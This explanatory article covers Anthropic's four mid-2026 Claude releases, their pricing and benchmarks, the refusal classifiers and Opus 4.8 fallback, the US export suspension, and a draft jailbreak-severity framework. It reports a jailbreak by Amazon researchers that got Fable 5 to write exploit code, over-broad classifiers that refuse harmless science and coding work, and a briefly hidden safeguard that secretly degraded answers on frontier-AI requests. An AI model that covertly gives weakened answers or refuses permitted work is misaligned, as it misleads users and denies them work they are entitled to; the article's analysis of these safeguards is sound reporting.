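# Anthropic's four Claude model releases of June and July 2026

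## Anthropic's models and release intervals before June 2026

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released four Claude models in June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Claude models are large language models that read text and images and write text, including computer code. When they have access to tools, they can also work through long tasks on a computer on their own. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July because the US government had directed Anthropic to suspend access to them.

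Opus 5 was released 57 days after its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The release dates only partly support the idea that Anthropic has sharply sped up, although four models in about six weeks gives that impression and raises the worry that safety testing could not keep pace. Most of the apparent speed-up comes from several product lines launching one after another, and some comes from how people counted.

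### Tiers, tokens and effort

Anthropic sells Claude in tiers that differ in capability and price. Its spring 2026 guide, *Choosing the right Claude model*, recommends Haiku for quick answers and simple extraction, Sonnet for most everyday work such as coding and writing, and Opus for problems that need long reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic added the Mythos class, which its launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines as a tier above Opus in capability. Anthropic sells a Mythos-class model to the public under the name Fable. Version numbers mark generations and do not rank models across tiers. Sonnet 5, for example, performs slightly below Opus 4.8 on most work.

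According to the same guide from Anthropic, each release is a separate training run rather than a patch on the previous version, so a new version may be less suited to some tasks than the one before it. Safety can also change between versions. A good safety test result for Opus 4.7 is some evidence about Opus 4.8, but Anthropic still has to run the tests again.

Developers pay by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Anthropic charges one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 5 costs $5 and $25, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, and Sonnet 5 costs $2 and $10, according to *Claude Sonnet 5*. A programming job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 20,000 tokens of changes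 would cost $3 on Fable 5, $1.50 on Opus 5 and 60 cents on Sonnet 5. Anthropic set the current Opus rate in November 2025, in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The older Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 cost three times as much, $15 and $75, according to its *Models overview*. Subscribers have a usage limit instead, and Opus uses it up faster than Sonnet or Haiku does.

The example assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for the job, which is rarely true. Sonnet 5 came with a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Waters (2026) reports in *Anthropic Launches Lower-Cost Claude Sonnet 5* that it can turn the same content into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the same price per token, some documents would therefore cost about a third more to process.

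The effort setting changes the token count much more. Anthropic introduced it with Opus 4.5, and the models of June and July 2026 have five levels: low, medium, high (the default), xhigh and max. Effort affects everything a model writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a model on higher effort reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before it returns to the user. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Effort*, describes the setting as a signal rather than a strict budget, so a model on low effort will still think about a hard enough problem, but less than it would on higher effort.

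On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 while writing 76% fewer tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points above Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens. A model with a higher price per token can therefore be cheaper per task, and readers need to know the effort level to interpret a benchmark score or cost comparison.

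### System cards, snapshots and the Responsible Scaling Policy

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document reporting tests of the model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages. Besides benchmark scores, it covers whether the model refuses harmful requests, is honest, resists hijacking by outsiders while it uses tools, and deceives its users or sabotages their work. Anthropic ran these tests itself except where the card names an outside tester. Those testers included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in them.

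Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without safeguards or training against harm, and the final candidate for release. Testers can learn little about whether a model could help with a weapon if it refuses to, so they use helpful-only snapshots. Anthropic assessed dangerous capabilities by the highest score any snapshot reached, which guards against underestimating the model. There is no equally simple method for assessing behavior, because training continues after an early snapshot and can change how the model acts. Tests on early snapshots are therefore weaker evidence of how the released model will behave, and a shorter interval between the last snapshot and the launch leaves less time to test the version customers get.

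The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's own set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it must test for and what protections each level of capability requires. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams first tested the model and reported on its capabilities. A separate internal team then critiqued the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision. The assessment covered the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to automate AI research. A model would cross the research threshold, which Anthropic calls AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a fully remote junior researcher at the company.

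By February 2026 this procedure already depended heavily on judgment. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer rule out the research threshold from automated tests alone. The company relied instead on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or soon to come, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tooling. The sample was small, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", repeating a sentence from the Opus 4.5 card. The Opus 4.6 card also has a subsection titled "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", so the tension between schedule and testing predates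 the summer releases.

Some of the labels had changed by June. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses "CB-1" for capabilities related to making known chemical and biological weapons and "CB-2" for those related to making novel ones.

Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report that assesses all its models together, separate from the system card it publishes for each new model at launch. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic promised a forerunner of this document, a sabotage risk report, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. The company planned to publish the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 shortly after launch, so customers would have the model before outsiders could read the full argument for its safety.

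### Release dates and intervals

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, its log of changes for customers, except the date for Claude Mythos Preview, which has no entry there. Other sources support the two dates that matter most for the 57-day figure, although one gives a different weekday for the Opus 5 launch. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 28 May for that model. The News International's *Anthropic rolls out Opus 5 AI model* (2026) gives Friday for the Opus 5 launch, which matches 24 July, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) gives Thursday.

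| Date | Model | Tier | Days since previous public launch | Days since previous model in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Opus | 40 | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Opus | 73 | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet | 12 | 141 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (selected organizations only) | Mythos class | – | first in the tier |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Opus | 58 | 70 |
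| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus | 42 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos class | 12 | about two months |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet | 21 | 133 |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Opus | 24 | 57 |

Opus releases did not speed up in July. The gaps between releases since Opus 4.5 were 73, 70, 42 and 57 days, an average of about 60, and Opus 5 came after a gap two weeks longer than Opus 4.8's. Opus 5.5 followed in September, after another 60 days. If any Opus release was hurried, it was Opus 4.8, which was a small step. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's description of the model as "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor". Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts Opus 4.8 at 160 and Opus 4.7 at 157. Sonnet releases hardly sped up either, with gaps of 141 days before Sonnet 4.6 and 133 before Sonnet 5.

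Across all tiers, Anthropic's public launches from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 came 46 days apart on average. The next three came after intervals of 12, 21 and 24 days, an average of 19. So Anthropic launched models more than twice as often, although new versions of Opus and Sonnet did not come out much more often than before. It had added the Mythos class to its schedule, and new models in three tiers happened to be due within a few weeks of each other.

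In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic also released models in three tiers within 56 days, with Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. It released three tiers of the fifth generation in 45 days. By that comparison the pace rose by about a quarter, which is noticeable but much less dramatic than the headlines suggested. The comparison understates the change in one respect, because the summer series included a Mythos-class model instead of Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. The Mythos class has the most dangerous capabilities and presumably needs the most testing.

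### Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld

The 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are the shortest gap of the summer, but that gap is misleading because Anthropic had had a Mythos-class model in use since April. It gave that model, Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It argued that a model of this class could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper for attackers. The company said in April that it hoped to offer the same capability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

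The model itself apparently did not improve much between April and June. Anthropic told Glasswing members to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases", and in the system card it rates Mythos 5 only modestly ahead on cyber tasks. The larger change on 9 June was in who could use such a model. New safeguards, which pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, made this possible, and Anthropic had been improving them for a few months. The 12-day gap is therefore very weak evidence of how long Fable 5 took to build or test.

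### Four products, three models

The count of four comes from press coverage of Opus 5. Axios called it Anthropic's "fourth Claude 5 model release in less than two months", and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, listed Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 as the earlier three.

Four is the correct count of product names, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported this on launch day, and Anthropic's system card for the pair, *Claude Fable 5*, describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model". They differ in their safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts for the approved users of Mythos 5. The release notes have a single launch entry for 9 June, under the name Fable 5. Anthropic therefore released four products, based on three underlying models, on three dates in 45 days.

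The count is also four if it includes Opus 4.8 and treats Fable and Mythos as one launch, alongside Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. These launches span 57 days, which is also less than two months. Axios's wording excludes this count because Opus 4.8 is not a Claude 5 model. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) is worded more loosely and fits both counts.

For most customers, the four releases amounted to three new models, because only a small group could use Mythos 5. They also count as three for safety testing, because what Anthropic learned about the abilities and behavior of the model behind Fable 5 applied to Mythos 5 as well. Fable 5's safeguards needed testing too, because if they failed, an ordinary customer would have something close to Mythos 5.

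## 9 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model released in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. Mythos 5 lacks some or all of these classifiers. The names are also close in meaning. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic says "fable" comes from the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", which it calls akin to the Greek *mythos*.

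Anthropic's documents differ on how many safeguards it removed for Mythos 5. According to the launch post, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing and planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a separate group of researchers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page for developers, describes Mythos 5 as having none of the classifiers. Under both descriptions, Glasswing partners could use the model's full hacking ability.

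### Project Glasswing in the week before launch

Project Glasswing began in April with roughly 50 partners, who used Mythos Preview to search their own software for security flaws. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 organizations.

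Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. When Anthropic published these figures, reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. The model therefore overrated severity fairly often but seldom reported a flaw that did not exist, so an attacker with the same tool would also get mostly real leads.

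In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop", as had all other AI developers to its knowledge. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It seems unlikely that the company solved the problem in seven days. The earlier post described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. Anthropic apparently decided to launch without the precision, since by its own account the safeguards it released on 9 June were strong but imprecise.

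### What happens to a risky request

The classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for four kinds of content. One is cybersecurity, where they look for attempts to build malware, exploit software flaws, or carry out other steps of an attack, such as scouting a target. Legitimate security work can also trigger them.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions, but for Fable 5 it widened the block to most biology and chemistry requests. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models, without being trained for the task, outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

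The third area is distillation, which means training a competing model on a stronger model's output. The classifiers check for, among other things, requests for Fable 5 to write out its internal reasoning, which it otherwise shows only as a summary or not at all. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, assumes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that such reasoning is especially useful for distillation. The fourth area is frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. At launch, Anthropic handled this area differently and hid how it did so.

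If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's web, desktop or mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. The API, which developers use to connect their own programs to the model, does not switch models by default. Instead, it returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal counts as a successful response rather than an error, so a program that does not check for refusals may show its user an empty answer.

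Developers who want Opus 4.8 to take over when Fable 5 refuses a request must include fallback in every request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no setting turns it on for a whole account, and that developers can easily leave it out of requests sent by a retry button or a sub-agent (a helper that does part of a larger task). Sending the same request to Fable 5 again only produces another refusal.

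A classifier can also interrupt an answer halfway through. If the user can already see part of the answer, Opus 4.8 continues from where Fable 5 stopped. The API may then keep sending that conversation to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, because the classifiers would probably flag it again. This avoids repeated refusals, but a single false alarm can leave the user without the stronger model for the rest of the conversation.

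Under Anthropic's rules, if a classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 has written anything, customers pay only for the answer from Opus, at Opus rates. If the block comes after Fable 5 has begun to write, they pay for both attempts. The Decoder's report that rerouted requests still count toward billing and push up costs is therefore only partly true.

Anthropic later used classifier refusals and fallback in newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as well. On 1 September, it released the next Mythos-class model, again in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

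### False alarms in exchange for an earlier release

Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

A classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. A developer can immediately reduce the first kind of error by flagging anything near a dangerous topic, but this increases the second. Reducing both requires a better classifier, which takes time and many examples of real requests to build. Anthropic chose the quicker approach, writing that its priority for biology and chemistry was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the system card, Anthropic gives the same reason for all the classifiers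 and promises to make them more precise after launch. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, also told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

Anthropic therefore accepted more inconvenience for people with harmless requests so that it could release earlier without weakening protection against misuse. That is reasonable, and much better than launching with classifiers that miss misuse. But it depends on the classifiers recognizing harmful requests even when someone disguises them, which flagging more topics does not guarantee.

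The 5% average is also a poor guide to how often a particular user will see fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models and had access before launch, recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. It recorded 2% on GDPval-AA, its test of office work. In Anthropic's own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of trials fell back. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. Benchmarks contain more hard science than everyday work does, so these figures overstate how often a typical customer will see fallback. For a biologist or a security engineer, they are probably more accurate than 5%.

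False alarms did less harm when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with this fallback. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. A chemist who used the API without setting up fallback would probably have done better using Opus 4.8 from the start. In the apps, the same chemist would have lost little on such questions, because Opus 4.8 answered most of them correctly.

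Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5 a "super exciting release" but also noticed the false alarms, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### What the model could do

The system card gives separate results for the two versions on some tests. The Fable 5 scores include answers from Opus 4.8 where the safeguards triggered.

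| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (difficult software fixes) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| FrontierCode, Main subset | – | 46.3% | 34.3% | 25.5% |
| FrontierCode, Diamond subset | – | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | – | 1932 | 1890 | 1769 |

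The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary programming, but on Terminal-Bench they removed about 70% of the lead over Opus 4.8, from 5.3 points for Mythos 5 to 1.6 for Fable 5. Fable 5 was also barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on that benchmark. A customer who read only the Mythos 5 scores would have expected too much of Fable 5 on this kind of work.

FrontierCode gives the clearest evidence of a large improvement. The software company Cognition built this benchmark of 150 tasks, which maintainers of open-source projects wrote from real changes to those projects. A model gets the code and a description of one problem, then works alone until it has a solution. Hidden tests check whether the solution works, and further criteria cover its quality. Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the harder Diamond subset and about a third higher on the Main subset. Even at medium effort,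 it beat every other model at any effort level, so the improvement did not come only from using more tokens.

Broader tests show a smaller lead. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests. It ranked first, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and 3.5 ahead of Opus 4.8. The Decoder summed this up in a headline as twice the cost for 5.7 percent more performance. The arithmetic is correct, but an average over many tests is a poor guide to the value of a model whose advantage is mostly in the hardest tasks.

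Anthropic claimed that Fable 5's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task, and a change to the GDPval-AA test offers some support. The test compares models' work in pairs and converts the results into ratings on the usual chess scale. Fable 5 initially led Opus 4.8 by 42 points, which means it would win about 56% of comparisons. On 16 June Artificial Analysis released a new version that raised the limit from 100 steps per task to 250, and the lead rose to 180 points, or about 74% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis also changed the judges, so the higher step limit may not account for all of the increase. It revised the whole index at the same time, so the score of 64.9 is not comparable with later ones. But on Agents' Last Exam, which also uses long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without fallback, slightly below GPT-5.5's 23.8%.

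In the launch post, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in one day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The two-month figure is an estimate, since no team did the work, and Anthropic does not say how much checking the result needed. Changes of this kind also tend to be repetitive, which suits a model that can keep going for a day. The report is good evidence that such jobs had become possible, but weaker evidence about how much faster an engineering team would be overall.

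### Price, subscriptions and data retention

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8 and less than half as much as Mythos Preview. From the first day, developers could use as much as they were willing to pay for. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge through 22 June, although it counted against their usage limits at twice the rate of Opus. From 23 June they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to restore the model to the plans. Anthropic expected very high demand and wrote that it would "rather give access sooner than later". The government's directive ended the offer to subscribers early, on 12 June.

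Under a new rule, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, and business customers cannot opt for zero retention. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It keeps the data to detect attacks spread across many harmless-looking requests, which a classifier looking at one request at a time would miss. It also planned to use the data after launch to reduce false alarms from its overly broad safeguards.

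The rule made independent testing harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. It offered to publish results if it could test without handing them over.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

The launch post described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Only the 319-page system card mentioned a fourth, frontier AI development, where the safeguard worked without the user's knowledge. As the card first described it, when the system detected a request about developing frontier models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original.

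The card listed three methods for this. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training a small number of added or selected weights (the learned numbers that determine its responses). Anthropic estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. According to the system card, some early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress", and the company tracked signs of this before launch.

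Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build dangerous systems faster, without matching safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that ban against those most willing to ignore it.

Researchers objected within hours, many of them to the secrecy. A user who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it, or may abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. Lambert called an AI model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did for biology. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the practice "secret sabotage" and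 thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more generally that a company can train a model to behave well and still change its behavior while it is running, so users need guarantees about how the company runs the model as well as how it trains it.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic had it backwards. If the aim is to slow AI down, he said, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because then nobody moves the frontier forward. His proposal would slow the leader, whereas Anthropic was worried that developers with weaker safeguards would catch up. Who is right depends largely on whether Anthropic is safer than its competitors, which Anthropic is poorly placed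 to judge.

Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy the day after launch. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and on the API they would return a refusal with a reason. On 11 June the company revised the system card and recorded the change in its changelog, along with a few minor corrections. It added a fourth refusal category, "frontier_llm", to the developer documentation, which the launch-day guide had not listed.

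*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which also answers Lambert's question. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what sets it off, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic "to ship quickly with very few false positives". Anthropic had again compromised to launch sooner, but this time users could not see how the compromise affected them. Anthropic warned that with the replacement, users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

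Anthropic kept the restriction and added a reason for it. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a company spokesperson said the safeguards also protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Foreign adversaries might otherwise use Claude to improve their own chips. That would justify blocking some work on chip design, but it is a weaker reason to stop an American researcher from building a training system. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Customers had little time with the visible safeguards before Fable 5 went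 offline on 12 June.

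## 12 June to 1 July: Fable 5 withdrawn, Sonnet 5 released, Fable 5 restored

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 30 June it released Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that the order did not cover, and it restored Fable 5 the next day.

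### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and its report in News Times (2026) quotes the central demand: "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export of the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

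The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A Canadian engineer at the company's San Francisco office, for example, could no longer use the model without a license.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order applied only to foreigners. It left its other models running. Fortune reported the shutdown shortly after midnight in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm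 Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

### The reasons for the order

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, but Reuters, which saw the letter on 15 June, reported that he did give a reason. According to the Reuters story, which the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named a danger that the export rules cover but apparently offered no evidence that it had grown since the launch on 9 June.

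Amazon researchers had since reported a jailbreak for Fable 5, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of this report. The researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and had not mentioned exploit code.

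Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, an older model from its cheapest tier. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. If these results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. The tests don't show whether the same jailbreak would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 is far more capable than Haiku.

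Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Amazon's report cannot explain the whole order, because it was about safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted, at least for cybersecurity, for approved users of Mythos 5. The fear of diversion applies to both models, since a foreign intelligence service could want either one. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials knew who would be using it. Anyone could buy Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers, and it stayed off the market until Anthropic had improved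 them.

### Export law applied to a chatbot

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can notify a single company that a particular export needs a license. Lawyers often call such a notice an "is informed" letter, according to VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*. BIS can therefore restrict one company's product without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

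HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence body will obtain an item. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

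Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter used this concept, so it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the export rules fit Claude awkwardly. Claude's users receive only the text it writes, not the model itself. That text does not exist until they ask a question, so they have at most "potential access" to it, which BIS has said does not count as a release. Putting the models on Commerce's list of controlled items would have suited the case better and was possible in principle, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that BIS rescinded in May 2025.

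The essay's argument seems strong, but it was of little immediate use to Anthropic, because a company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to test a legal theory by keeping its model online.

### What Anthropic changed, and the two return dates

On 15 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington to negotiate, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States.

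Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. At launch, false alarms had mainly affected biologists and security engineers. The increase would affect ordinary programmers, and programming was one of the main reasons to pay for Fable 5.

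Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before release. Its staff will help officials test both. The company also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let officials test the fixes, and provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.

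Much of this extended existing work. Anthropic had cooperated with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and the government was among those who tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. That did not prevent the order of 12 June, so it is unclear how well more testing of the same kind would protect Anthropic from another order.

Anthropic learned late on Tuesday 30 June that the export controls were ending, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick announced the change on X, writing that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and that exporting them no longer required a license. In a post that Willison (2026) preserves, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access "tomorrow". Customers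 got Fable 5 back on Wednesday 1 July.

The export controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so some accounts give the first date and others the second. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* gives both. The controls lasted 18 days. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* counts a 19-day suspension, up to 1 July, and The Batch's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds it to three weeks.

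Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on it through 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits to keep using it.

### A framework for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the industry had no common scale for settling the question. With its redeployment announcement, Anthropic published a draft framework that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

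| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

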